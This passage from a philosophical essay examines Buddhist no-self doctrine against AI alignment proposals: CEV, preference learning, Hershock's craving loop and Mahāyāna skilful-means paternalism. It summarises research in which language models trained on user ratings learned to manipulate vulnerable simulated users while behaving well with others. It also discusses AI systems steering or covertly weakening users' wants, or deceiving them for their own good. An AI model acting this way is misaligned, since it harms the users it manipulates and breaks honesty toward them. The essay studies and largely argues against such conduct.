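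Yudkowsky's original rule requires little agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures and a lot to steer humanity into one. A future in which everyone stays exactly as they are now for ever is narrow, so the distant selves could probably prevent it. A future in which everyone has given up attachment to themselves is also narrow, so they would find it hard to bring about. This would suit Buddhists who want to keep the path to awakening open but think people have to walk it themselves. However, Yudkowsky demoted the rule so that a strong enough agreement could rewrite the whole procedure, and the rewritten version might have no such protection.

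Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, so the judge would have to allow for culture shock. A judge who saw a world in which nobody minded whether they survived would find it hard to tell whether its people had become wise or had lost something essential.

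### Starting from the foothills

Buddhists can object that CEV starts in the wrong place. Yudkowsky says that extrapolation must climb "from the foothills of your current self", but on the Buddhist account, craving has shaped much of that starting point. People would decide which of their desires should count while still believing that they are lasting selves.

The phrase "the people we wished we were" raises the same worry. Tom may wish he were richer, more admired and immune to old age. Wanting to be a grander version of oneself is a good example of what the Buddha called craving for existence, since his word for existence, *bhava*, also means "becoming". But some people's ideals involve less grasping, like Maya's wish to care about her farm without hating Tom, and CEV would count those too. The worry is most serious for people who have no wish to grasp less.

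The post *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* makes a related criticism without relying on Buddhism. It argues that we have no theory of what in a person can become wise, and that CEV does not provide one. Many Mahāyāna Buddhists believe it is buddha-nature, a capacity for awakening that they attribute to every sentient being. A Buddhist programmer might therefore want to tell the superintelligence to develop that capacity and ignore the rest of the person, or to consult only people who have already developed it.

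Yudkowsky rejects such shortcuts. A reader asked him whether a few individuals might have a better vision of the future than the collective. He replied that a machine can recognize wisdom only by somebody's standard of wisdom. If the programmers choose the standard, they are "taking over the world by proxy". He asks what we would say if al-Qaeda programmers told their machine to follow the wise men they had selected. Those programmers would be just as confident in their choice as the Buddhists are in theirs.

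On Arbital, he adds a comparison with two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept a machine with the other's figure built in, but both could accept one that worked it out from the evidence. The comparison is less helpful when people disagree about which evidence to trust, as they do about introspection. Even so, a Buddhist who would object to Christian programmers giving saints extra weight has a good reason not to ask them to give arhats extra weight.

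Yudkowsky also thinks that Buddhists would lose nothing if they were right. If there is a moral argument that any open-minded human would have to accept, extrapolated people would accept it and CEV would act on it. He does not expect to find such an argument, but says that anyone who believes one exists is already "covered".

This answer handles the arguments for no-self well, but it is weaker if understanding the doctrine takes years of practice. An open-minded person may not want to meditate for ten years, and a procedure that respects her wishes may never work out what she would think if she did. A Buddhist can object that the procedure leaves out the decisive evidence, though the critics' doubt about what the training reveals applies here too.

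Other critics worry that extrapolation would change people too much. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. The hunter might have become the scientist with a different upbringing, but that does not mean he really wants to solve puzzles. The post concludes that people have no set of values they "really" want. A commenter replies that the wiser self is only an adviser, and that someone can recommend a film without wishing to see it again. An awakened Tom could also recommend a house by the river without wanting one. But a different starting point might still have produced different advice, and Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions of volition might lead to different stable results.

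How much this matters depends on what CEV is for. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority", and described carrying it out as his attempt "not to be a jerk". That is a version of the fairness claim, and it does not require anyone's wishes to be free of delusion. On Arbital he goes further, holding that when people ask what is right, they are asking what an idealized version of themselves would want. If everyone starts out deluded and the idealization does not cure them, even their idealized versions would be wrong about what is right. The Buddhist objection is therefore stronger against this theory of ethics than against CEV as a fair way for people who disagree to share a future.

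### Who gets a vote?

Even a fair procedure requires a decision about whom to treat fairly. When asked why the superintelligence should not follow each individual's volition, Yudkowsky replies, "How would you define what constitutes an 'individual'?" Six-month-old babies do not want to become adults, so a machine that extrapolated a baby's mind in isolation might produce a strange "super-infant". Programmers who permanently built a definition of the individual into the system would have to get it exactly right the first time. He prefers to start with humanity as a whole, which could later change the definition or even give chimpanzees a say.

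A Buddhist will agree that "individual" is a convention that people may need to revise, but the first round also needs a convention. The Arbital version includes every living human because people can settle on this simple boundary without a long fight. Like the Abhidharma defence of talk about persons, this justification appeals to usefulness and not to any deep fact about selves. A commenter on the page doubts that the boundary is so obvious. Other people might want to include the dead or future generations, or to weight people by their present influence.

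Later rounds may not correct a bad first choice. Suppose Tom makes two copies of himself, and the residents of the valley have to decide whether copies can vote. Tom and his copies favour one vote per body, while Maya and Ruth favour one vote per original person.

| Rule used for the count | Votes for one per body | Votes for one per original person | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per body | 3 | 2 | One per body |
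| One vote per original person | 1 | 2 | One per original person |

Whichever rule the residents use to count the votes wins, so they would keep the rule they started with even if they were all well informed and thought clearly. The no-self doctrine does not settle which rule to use, since it implies that there is no deep fact about whether Tom and his copies are one person or three.

Yudkowsky is not very worried that there may be several stable endpoints, as long as people end up in a good place to live. A Buddhist could take the same attitude and choose whichever convention leads to the least suffering. But she would then be using suffering to decide whose preferences count before counting any preferences.

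## What does the objection say to AI systems built to satisfy preferences?

CEV is still a proposal, but developers already train AI systems to give people what they prefer. The Buddhist arguments apply more directly to these systems than to CEV, because the systems mostly respond to people's current wants.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most work on making AI serve human values is "preferentist". They describe preferentism as a cluster of four theses:

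1. People act roughly as if they were trying to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. Being rational means maximizing expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

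Researchers who defend the fourth thesis often rely on Harsanyi's theorem, with the AI system taking the place of the moral judge.

### Inferring wants from choices

To learn what people prefer, many programs watch what they choose and assume that they usually, but not always, choose what they like best. The standard formula for this is:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, U(c) is the option's expected utility for them, and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. They choose at random if β is zero and almost never make a mistake if it is very high.

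Suppose an addict takes a drug on nineteen occasions out of twenty. The formula then implies that taking it has about 2.9/β more utility for him than refusing it. For any positive β, the program infers that he prefers the drug and counts the one refusal as a mistake. If the addict believes on reflection that he would be better off without the drug, Harsanyi would have concluded the opposite.

A negative β, which would mean that the addict reliably picks what he likes least, would fit the same choices equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a program cannot rule out such explanations just by favouring simpler ones. They suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and thought, which gives more weight to choices made after longer deliberation. That would help with the addict, but less with craving as Buddhists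 understand it, because they think people can deliberate for years and still mistake passing things for lasting ones.

### How preferentist is present practice?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this program scores highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the raters are usually judging how well an answer meets standards such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, rather than saying what they want for their own lives. The chatbot therefore learns an approximation of those standards, although the method looks like the third and fourth theses put into practice.

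The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, also combines preferences with other standards. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values OpenAI has reorganized the document around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls the first the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them." Users and developers direct the model within limits OpenAI sets, and the model should use past conversations and other context to work out what people prefer.

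The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version of the Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully follow the Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The Spec is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's aims than of how its models behave.

OpenAI's aim is only partly preferentist, since a model that followed the Spec would sometimes refuse to do what a user wanted. But the starting point is still what matters to the user. Harm minimization might lead a model to resist some of a user's cravings, such as one for a drug. The Buddhist argument also covers wants that break no rule and hurt nobody else, such as Tom's wish to be the most admired man in the valley.

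### Objections with and without Buddhism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize all four theses without appealing to Buddhism. Their main objection is that a preference records which option someone ranks higher but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health, and sometimes they cannot weigh these against each other. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not think them equally good. A utility function has to give each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as equal, even though she does neither.

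They also object that expected utility theory covers how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are worth having. Oppressive or addictive surroundings can change what a person wants. Her new preferences are not necessarily better or worse informed than her old ones, so giving her more information may not help an AI system decide which to serve.

Buddhists can accept most of this. Ruth, for example, had no utility function, because her dispositions ranked the valley's futures in a circle. The two sides disagree about what lies behind a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect to find values that an AI system should respect, while Buddhists expect to find, in many cases, a pleasant feeling and a habit of grasping. An assistant that understood how Maya's preference for farmland grew out of love for her family's fields would largely meet the first objection, but a Buddhist would still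 ask whether she could bear to lose the fields.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also disagree with many Buddhists about what a person is. One way to handle changing preferences is to treat a person as a series of stages and add up what each stage wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Korsgaard, reply that this ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person and not just "a collection of consciousness moments". Many Buddhists think a person ultimately is roughly such a collection, though they can accept the unity as a useful convention.

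Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles rather than aim to satisfy preferences. A good assistant does not claim to know which of two very different careers is better for someone. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it might try to dissuade her if she wanted to harm someone in anger. Where AI systems affect many people, everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is more realistic than building one machine to maximize humanity's combined preferences, which would be too hard to compute and would concentrate immense power.

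Negotiation does not cure craving, since the residents of the valley could all agree to an app that kept them craving. But the case for negotiated standards is mainly a version of the fairness claim, which does not depend on curing craving. Negotiation also allows for many kinds of AI system, so Ruth could choose an assistant that helped her meditate while Tom chose one that helped him shop.

### Hershock's loop

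So far we have treated people's wants as something an AI system finds and then serves. The philosopher Peter Hershock thinks that serving them changes them. Hershock (2020), in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*, bases his argument on karma, by which he means that people's persistent values, intentions and actions lead to matching patterns of experience and opportunity. In outline:

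1. People show what they want by what they look at, click on and ask for.
2. AI systems use this record to give them what they want with less effort and delay.
3. This trains people in wanting, because "getting better at getting what we want depends on getting better at wanting".
4. To keep wanting, they have to keep feeling that something is missing, so nothing they get satisfies them for long.
5. Their new wants add to the record, and the process starts again.

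Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, adds that choice without friction puts two kinds of freedom at risk. Freedom of attention is, roughly, the ability to decide what to attend to and to stay with it. Freedom of intention is the ability to decide what to aim for. He argues that freedom of intention requires freedom of attention, and that without freedom of intention, choice is no longer distinct from compulsion. Suppose Tom picks up his phone to apologize to Maya, but sees a video about model towns, watches six more and orders a model railway without ever apologizing. He chose each step, but he never decided to spend the evening that way.

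*AI as Karmic Accelerator*, a Buddhism & AI Initiative essay based on Hershock's work, distinguishes tools from technologies. Someone can put down a hammer, but it is hard to do without a smartphone once everyone else relies on one. It also distinguishes problems from predicaments. In a problem, people agree on the end and need a better means to it, as when they build electric cars to reduce traffic emissions. In a predicament, people's ends conflict, and they can resolve it only by changing some of those ends. By default, an AI system that learns to pursue people's ends more effectively will make predicaments worse. If Tom's assistant is excellent at campaigning for the town and Maya's is equally good at campaigning for the farm, both users get exactly the help they wanted, but the dispute in the valley becomes more bitter.

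This last point does not depend on craving, and it is partly convincing. But the same assistants could also help Tom and Maya find a compromise if either of them asked.

### Does getting more lead to wanting more?

The third and fourth steps of Hershock's loop are the doubtful ones. People often become better at getting something without wanting more of it. If an assistant finds Tom a plumber in one minute instead of an hour, he does not start wanting more plumbers. As Ānanda told Uṇṇābha, a desire can end when someone reaches its goal.

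Hershock's argument depends on how many new wants each satisfied want produces, as a simple model (not his) shows. Suppose Tom starts with ten wants, an AI system satisfies them all, and each satisfied want leads on average to half a new one. He will have five new wants in the next round, then two or three, and about twenty in total before they run out. But if each satisfied want leads on average to 1.1 new ones, he will have about 67 new wants twenty rounds after the first. A faster system gets through more rounds in a year, so in the second case Tom's wants multiply faster, while in the first they only run out sooner.

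The number probably varies by kind of want. It may be well below one for plumbers and above one for short videos or praise. Hershock and the *Karmic Accelerator* essay argue that the loop exists, but neither measures it.

Researchers could test Hershock's argument by randomly giving people one of three assistants for a year. The first would carry out requests at once. The second would do the same tasks but sometimes pause to ask what the request was for. The third would work like the first but also try to keep people using it. The researchers would record how many things people wanted, how upset they were when they could not have them, how long they could concentrate without the assistant, and how easily they gave it up. The argument predicts that the first group would do worse than the second. If only the third group did badly, the cause would be products that compete for attention, not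 satisfying preferences as such.

A bad result for the first group would support the claim that easy satisfaction strengthens wanting, which many non-Buddhists could accept. It would not show that the group's members had come to believe more firmly in a lasting self.

### Systems that profit from changing people

An AI system may also change people's wants because doing so makes them easier to satisfy. Suppose a system can either serve Tom as he is or gradually turn him into someone who mainly wants short videos:

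| How to score the result out of 10 | Leave Tom as he is | Turn him into a video fan |
|---|---|---|
| By the preferences he has now | 6 | 2 |
| By the preferences he ends up with | 6 | 9 |

A system that uses the second row will change him. The first row looks safer, but it would also count against teaching Tom to love the piano if he does not care for music now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of defining what an AI system should do when it can influence preferences. Each either tended to allow influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers need a way to tell legitimate changes of values from illegitimate ones, and that it is not obvious how to find one.

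Buddhists have a possible test, which is to approve of changes that reduce grasping and object to changes that increase it, whichever of Tom's preferences the system uses as its standard. This explains why turning him into a video fan seems worse than teaching him the piano, as long as he does not become obsessed with the piano. But the test comes from a theory of what makes lives go well, and people who reject that theory will not accept the test as neutral.

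An AI assistant can have an incentive to change people even without advertising. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant whose total score is the sum of its scores in every situation where someone uses it. If an evening of piano lessons usually scores 3 and an evening of videos scores 8, the assistant can raise its total by steering Tom towards videos. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing assistants that do their best within each situation but have no preference between situations. This would remove the reason to steer Tom, although he might still fall into the habit of asking for videos because they arrive instantly.

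*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides some experimental evidence of steering. Language models trained to get good ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those who were open to it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behave well with the rest. Training on approval can therefore produce manipulation, but an experiment with simulated users cannot show whether real people would end up craving more.

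Experiments on whether chatbots can change real people's opinions would not settle this either. Someone can change her mind about a tax without wanting anything more intensely, and a smoker can be convinced that smoking is bad for him but still crave cigarettes as much as ever. Hershock's loop works through repeated reward, which may affect habits much more than opinions.

### Only engagement, or all satisfaction?

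Hershock mainly criticizes what he calls the attention economy, in which companies earn money by capturing people's attention and quickly replacing one desire with another. An assistant that books Tom a dentist appointment and then leaves him alone doesn't fit that description. Hershock also wants to redesign AI systems rather than abolish them, so that they support skilled human practices instead of replacing them, foster concentration, promote freedom of attention and intention, and leave room for people to develop their abilities through effort.

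Some of his criticism goes further. Buddhistdoor's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology* warns that systems which anticipate and carry out people's intentions are "delinking attention and effort". That would also apply to the dentist booking. If people can develop attention only through effort, an assistant that saves them effort may weaken their attention, even if its makers are honest.

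Saving effort does not always have this result. A washing machine may give someone an extra hour to meditate. Buddhist monks have long depended on lay people to cook for them, and the tradition regards this as a help to their training. But monks are supposed to eat what they are given, so the arrangement saves them work without giving them practice in choosing exactly what they like. An assistant that learns Tom's tastes would give him that practice every day.

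The loop argument is thus most plausible against products that make money from attention. It has some force against any system that maximizes satisfied wants and can influence which wants people have. It is weak against an assistant that only does the limited tasks people bring to it. The older argument about craving still applies to such an assistant, since a task can serve a craving without creating new ones. But that is a criticism of some of what people ask for, and it would apply equally to a human secretary doing the same tasks.

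### Care as a design principle

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) use Buddhist ideas to propose what AI should aim for instead, taking the bodhisattva as their model. They define stress as the difference between a being's current state and its optimal state, and suggest the word as a translation of *dukkha*. They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it.

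Doctor and colleagues compare beings by how far their goals can reach in space and time. A bacterium can manage the sugar concentration around it. A dog probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, while people can care about what happens after they die. When someone takes the bodhisattva vow, her powers stay the same, but the range of what she cares about becomes infinite. Doctor and colleagues think that AI systems built around such a commitment would become more intelligent as well as kinder, because they would have to detect and understand far more.

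A wide concern may motivate someone to learn, but it does not give her the ability. Doctor and colleagues also consider Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, whose concern is as wide as the bodhisattva's because he wants to prevent every being from awakening. They reply that he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less knowledge than transforming them. That seems doubtful, since stopping every awakening would require keeping track of everyone who might be about to awaken.

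For people's preferences, the important question is who decides which state is optimal. Suppose each resident's favourite future for the valley is the optimal one, and their stress is the number of points by which another future falls short of it:

| Future | Tom's stress | Maya's stress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Town | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Forest | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The town causes the least stress, followed by the forest and then the farmland, which is the same ranking that Harsanyi's sum gives with equal weights. If preferences determine the optimal state, a machine that relieves everyone's stress is a machine that satisfies preferences. It could also reduce total stress to zero by getting Tom and Maya to stop minding what happens to the valley. Doctor and colleagues recommend enlarging goals rather than dissolving them, but they are discussing the goals of whoever takes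 the vow. They give no rule for choosing between satisfying Tom's wants and changing them, or for helping someone who does not want the care offered.

### Four principles and a test

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, want to build Buddhist insights into the way an AI system represents the world, because they expect very capable systems to find ways around rules that people impose from outside. They propose four principles:

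1. **Mindfulness** is continuous monitoring of the system's own processes and the consequences of its actions, so that it can notice and correct goals that have crept in.
2. **Emptiness** means treating every goal, belief and value as an approximation that depends on context.
3. **Non-duality** means giving up a strict boundary between self and other, so that the system does not treat others as opponents.
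4. **Boundless care** is concern for the flourishing of all beings without favouring any of them.

In a pilot test, they prompted GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, to reflect on these principles before it answered. Its performance improved on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests, particularly when the prompt combined the principles. This is encouraging, but the test only measured how a model responds to one kind of prompt, and the principles were not built into the system. To credit the improvement to Buddhism, researchers would also need to show that the principles work better than an equally long instruction to think carefully about harm. A chatbot can also refuse to explain how to make a bomb without following any principle about whether people should get what they crave, so a better safety score doesn't show that it follows one.

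Both proposals rely on the traditional idea that understanding no-self leads to concern for others. The Tibetan monastics had apparently learned the doctrine without absorbing it, which is a reason for caution. A prompt likewise supplies the doctrine in words, and better answers on a safety test do not show that anything beyond the answers has changed.

The principle of emptiness could make an AI system safer for people whose preferences conflict. A system that treated "build Tom's town" as an approximate goal would be less likely to pursue it regardless of the harm to Maya. But it would have to treat "reduce suffering" as approximate too, and the four principles do not determine which of two approximate goals should take priority. The principle of boundless care also does not settle whether Tom's flourishing includes getting what he wants.

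Tom can expect a model that follows OpenAI's Spec to help him campaign for the town, within the limits that the company and the developer have set. If the machine is designed on either Buddhist model, he cannot tell from its principles whether it will help him, try to persuade him that he is grasping, or quietly weaken his wish for a town until it fades.

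## Does the doctrine permit overriding what people want?

If an AI system quietly weakened Tom's wish for a town, its makers could defend it by quoting some Buddhist scriptures. In Mahāyāna texts, the term skilful means (*upāya*) refers to adapting a teaching or action to help the recipient, sometimes by concealment. In the best-known examples, a father tricks his children and a ship's captain kills a passenger. But early Buddhist texts contain good reasons to think that nobody can free another person against her will.

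### The burning house

The story of the father comes from one of the most influential Mahāyāna scriptures. In the translation in Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra*, a rich old man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He is strong enough to carry them out, but the only door is narrow and he worries that some may fall and burn. So he tells them that the house is on fire and they must run. They don't know what fire is, and they keep playing. He then says that carts drawn by sheep, deer and oxen are waiting for them outside, and the children push past one another to reach them. Once they are safe, he gives every child the same kind of jewelled ox cart, finer than anything he promised.

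The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father deceived the children. Śāriputra says no, and adds that the father would not have deceived them even if he had given them nothing, because he meant to save their lives. This is hard to accept as an account of deception, since people often deceive others with good intentions, but it is much easier to accept that the father did nothing wrong.

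However, the Buddha compares himself to the father and all sentient beings to the children, including adults like Śāriputra, who had trained for years. The Buddha had taught his followers three paths with different goals, and Śāriputra believed he had already reached nirvana by one of them. The Buddha now explains that there is really only one path, which leads to full buddhahood, and that Śāriputra has not finished it.

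Goodman (2011), in *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, distinguishes weak paternalists, who override only people who cannot choose competently, such as small children, from strong paternalists, who also override competent adults. He explains this difference by the Mahāyāna view that ordinary people are so irrational that they resemble the insane in the relevant way. He thinks recent psychology supports this view and makes Kant's picture of people as rational less plausible.

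Someone who misjudges risks may still understand a warning, so evidence that people reason badly does not show that they are like the children in the burning house. When Tom learns that the town's site floods, he changes his mind, so nobody needs to lure him away with a story about carts. A Buddhist can answer that Tom understands floods but not craving. But then the planner has to show that he cannot understand craving, not just that he disagrees with her about it.

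People's approval after the fact is weak evidence that their treatment was justified if the treatment also changed what they approve of, as it would if a system turned Tom into a video fan. Śāriputra's joy when he learns the truth may therefore not justify the deception.

Scholars disagree about how far skilful means threatens people's freedom. Reeves (1998), in *Appropriate Means as an Ethical Doctrine in the Lotus Sūtra*, argues that it tells people to do what is good rather than what is expedient, and that the good is whatever will actually help someone else. Keown (1998), in *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra*, compares the sutra with four principles of modern medical ethics: respecting patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. He criticizes what he sees as the beginnings of a moral paternalism in Mahāyāna Buddhism. Both may be right, because a doctor who hides a diagnosis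 may want only what will actually help her patient and still have no right to decide what he should know.

### The captain's spear

*“Compassionate Killing” Revisited* (Sobisch 2021) translates and retells a story from the *Skill-in-Means Sutra* (*Upāyakauśalya*). A captain named Great Compassionate learns in a dream that a man on his ship is about to murder the five hundred merchants on board, all of whom are bodhisattvas. If the captain does nothing, the merchants will die and the murderer will go to hell. If he warns the merchants, they will kill the man and suffer for it in later lives. The captain kills the man with a spear, though he expects to spend a hundred thousand eons in hell for it. The man is reborn in a heaven. The captain, who will later become the Buddha, shortens his own time in the cycle of rebirth by a hundred thousand eons.

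Most people would accept without Buddhism that the captain may stop a massacre. Even Harsanyi, who let preferences decide almost everything, refused to count malicious ones. The claim that the captain helps the man he kills is unusual, and it depends on rebirth, because otherwise the man just loses his life. A Buddhist who doubts rebirth therefore can't use the story to justify harming people for their own good.

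Similar stories appear in the works of several major Mahāyāna philosophers. Jenkins (2011), in *On the auspiciousness of compassionate violence*, discusses many of them, including one by Asaṅga, a philosopher of about the fourth century, in which the killer stops a highway robber. Taken together, the accounts of such killings suggest roughly these conditions:

1. The person who acts is moved by compassion, without hatred or hope of gain.
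2. She knows what the other person is about to do and what will result from stopping him.
3. She has no gentler way to prevent the harm, and she regrets what she has to do.
4. She is willing to suffer for it herself.
5. The person she acts against benefits too.

Many Buddhists think that nobody can meet the first condition while killing. Sobisch draws on Rupert Gethin's finding that Pali commentators and Abhidharma philosophers regarded compassionate killing as psychologically impossible, because they thought the intention that leads directly to a killing always contains some aversion. Jigten Sumgön, a Tibetan master who died in 1217, accepted this. In his view, the captain's general motive was good and compassionate, but he had to feel hatred at the moment he used the spear. Each motive had its own result, so the good one did not cancel the bad one.

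This objection is strong against killing but weaker against deception. Jigten Sumgön accepted that a bodhisattva could keep a good motive from start to finish while stealing or lying. An AI system trying to steer people for their own good would be far more likely to lie to them than to kill them.

Jenkins and Sobisch also disagree about whether the captain suffers for the killing. The sutra later describes a thorn piercing the Buddha's foot, apparently as the killing's last result. Jenkins emphasizes the sutra's explanation that the Buddha only staged the injury to teach people about karma, and he finds general agreement among the Indian philosophers that compassionate violence can earn merit without any penalty. Sobisch thinks the sutra leaves open whether the captain suffered before he became the Buddha. If Jenkins is right, a person who sincerely expects to go to hell for others will not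 go there, but people who have read the philosophers may find it hard to sincerely expect hell.

### Who could certify the wisdom?

A court could investigate whether the captain had a gentler option, but it would have much more trouble establishing that he felt only compassion or that his dream was true. The texts can leave this problem aside because their readers already know that the captain is a future Buddha. People deciding whether to give a ruler or a machine the same freedom don't know in advance whether their trust will prove justified.

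Even Śāriputra, whom Buddhists traditionally regard as the wisest of the disciples, had trouble recognizing a Buddha. When he first heard the new teaching in the *Lotus Sutra*, he feared that the tempter Māra was impersonating the Buddha to confuse him. He rejected the idea because the Buddha teaches the real path and Māra does not, and because the Buddha's voice filled him with joy. But a skilled impostor would also claim to teach the real path, and might well fill people with joy.

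According to Jenkins, the seventh-century Madhyamaka philosopher Candrakīrti accepted the captain's killing but wrote a fierce attack on a king who wanted to justify violence as a way to maintain moral order. He thought bodhisattvas could use violence safely only because their minds were controlled and compassionate. Other authors set a lower standard. One sutra encourages a king to punish and even torture unruly people out of compassion, as long as he does not kill or permanently injure them, and it permits him to kill enemies in a war he has tried to avoid. Jenkins finds no sign that the king has to be a bodhisattva.

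In the *Mahāvaṃsa*, a chronicle by Sri Lankan monks, King Duṭṭhagāmaṇi wins a bloody war against the Tamils but takes no joy in it. Eight arhats, who are awakened people, come to comfort him. They assure him that the millions he has killed will not keep him out of heaven, because only one and a half of them count as people. One had accepted the Buddhist precepts, and another, who counts as half, had taken refuge in the Buddha. The rest, the arhats say, were no more than animals. The story is evidence that monks could imagine the wisest people they knew of excusing a massacre by their own side, though not of what an awakened person would really say.

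A test of wisdom would have to be extremely accurate if wisdom is rare. Suppose ten candidates in a thousand are wise enough to override other people's wishes, and a test passes all ten but also one in ten of the other 990. Then 109 candidates pass, and only about 9% of them are wise. Ambitious people and badly designed machines may also be more likely to apply than the wise.

Developers can test an AI system in thousands of imaginary situations, which nobody can do with a king. But someone has to decide which answers are wise before marking them. If Buddhists write the test, a high score may show only that the system's answers match Buddhist views, and a system trained on approval may learn to give answers the examiners like. The captain's motive is believable because he expects to suffer terribly for what he does, but developers can't get this kind of evidence from a machine that expects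 no punishment.

Goodman reaches a similar conclusion about politics. He thinks that some spiritual teachers may be morally permitted to deceive students for their own benefit, but that politicians are not qualified to have that power. Apart from any difference in wisdom, a student has usually chosen her teacher and can look for another, while citizens cannot easily leave their government, and nobody could leave a superintelligence that ran the whole planet. Because Goodman's argument for protecting people's liberty relies on their rulers being unqualified, it would be weaker against an AI system that had somehow proved its wisdom.

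### Buddhas only show the way

Verse 276 of the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of verses in Pali, gives a reason for restraint that does not depend on the ruler's faults. People must make the effort themselves, it says, because Buddhas only show the way. The reasoning behind the verse is roughly this:

1. Liberation is a change in how a person sees, feels and wants.
2. Nobody can make this change for someone else.
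3. So nobody can deliver liberation by force, however wise or powerful they are.

Early Buddhist discourses and monastic rules give weight to people's own judgment and choices. In one discourse, villagers called the Kālāmas complain that visiting teachers all praise their own doctrines and criticize everyone else's. The Buddha tells them to see for themselves which ways of acting lead to harm and which to happiness, rather than rely on tradition, scripture or a teacher's reputation. In another, he invites his disciples to investigate whether he is really awakened. Under the monastic rules, a candidate for full ordination has to ask for it, and the monks ask him whether he is a free man, whether he is in debt and whether his parents agree. A monk can leave by saying so to someone who understands him.

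But the early texts do not always defer to individual preferences. The Buddha also tells the Kālāmas to consider what wise people praise and blame. He had his son, Rāhula, ordained as a boy, and introduced the rule requiring parents' consent only after Rāhula's grandfather complained. When his half-brother Nanda wanted to give up the monastic life because he missed a beautiful woman, the Buddha promised him five hundred heavenly nymphs if he stayed, much as the father in the burning-house parable promises his children carts. Nanda trained hard to get the nymphs, became an arhat and no longer wanted them.

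Even so, in an early discourse that Jenkins quotes, the Buddha sets himself a stricter standard than skilful means in the *Lotus Sutra*, because what he says must be true. Prince Abhaya asks him whether he would ever say things that people do not want to hear. The Buddha asks what the prince would do if the baby on his lap put a pebble in its mouth. The prince says he would hook it out with his finger, even if he drew blood. The Buddha says that he too is sometimes willing to cause pain, out of compassion, by saying things that are unwelcome but true and beneficial. An AI system that followed this standard might tell Tom bluntly that the town would not make him happy, but it could not invent a flood.

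The argument from the *Dhammapada* is limited because force can achieve many things short of liberation. Banning gambling can't make people wise, but it can prevent some of them from losing their homes, and keeping a home may make it easier for them to meditate. The premise that nobody can change another person's wants for them is also less secure than it used to be. If a machine could remove craving by stimulating the brain, people might no longer have to achieve liberation through their own work.

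Buddhists could reply that removing a craving is not the same as understanding it. A man who no longer wants fame because someone has altered his brain may be calm, but he understands fame no better than before. This reply works if understanding is part of the goal. If the goal is only to stop the suffering that craving causes, as it is for Gloor, it is harder to say what the man lacks.

Where the premise holds, it supports a future that leaves people free to follow the path over one that pushes them along it. Yudkowsky's original rule about distant volitions supports the same choice.

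### Choice without a sovereign self

Many people protect choice because they think each person contains a self with the right to govern its own life. A Buddhist who rejects this self needs another reason, and the philosopher Jay Garfield finds one in compassion. He argues that compassion is more basic than rights but comes most easily towards family and friends. Rights are conventions that extend its protection to strangers, who can then demand decent treatment without having to be liked. This fits the Buddhist view that persons are real by convention, since the reason for such a right is that people suffer when others can do as they please with them.

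A ruler who thinks rights come from compassion can still have good reason to respect them when compassion seems to require ignoring them. A right protects strangers only if officials do not reconsider it each time they feel sure that they know better. If the ruler knows how often other rulers have been sure and wrong, she has good reason to bind herself too. Such rights are not absolute, and they protect Tom less than rights based on a sovereign self would, but they protect him in most cases where somebody merely thinks he is grasping.

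A second reason is that people can respond to reasons, whether or not they have selves. The philosopher Rick Repetti thinks meditation reveals more than this capacity. He says that in his own practice he becomes aware of a space in which all his thoughts, intentions and emotions are optional, and he suggests that he may be "this executive awareness itself". He warns that it is misleading and dangerous to infer from the no-self doctrine that nobody is autonomous.

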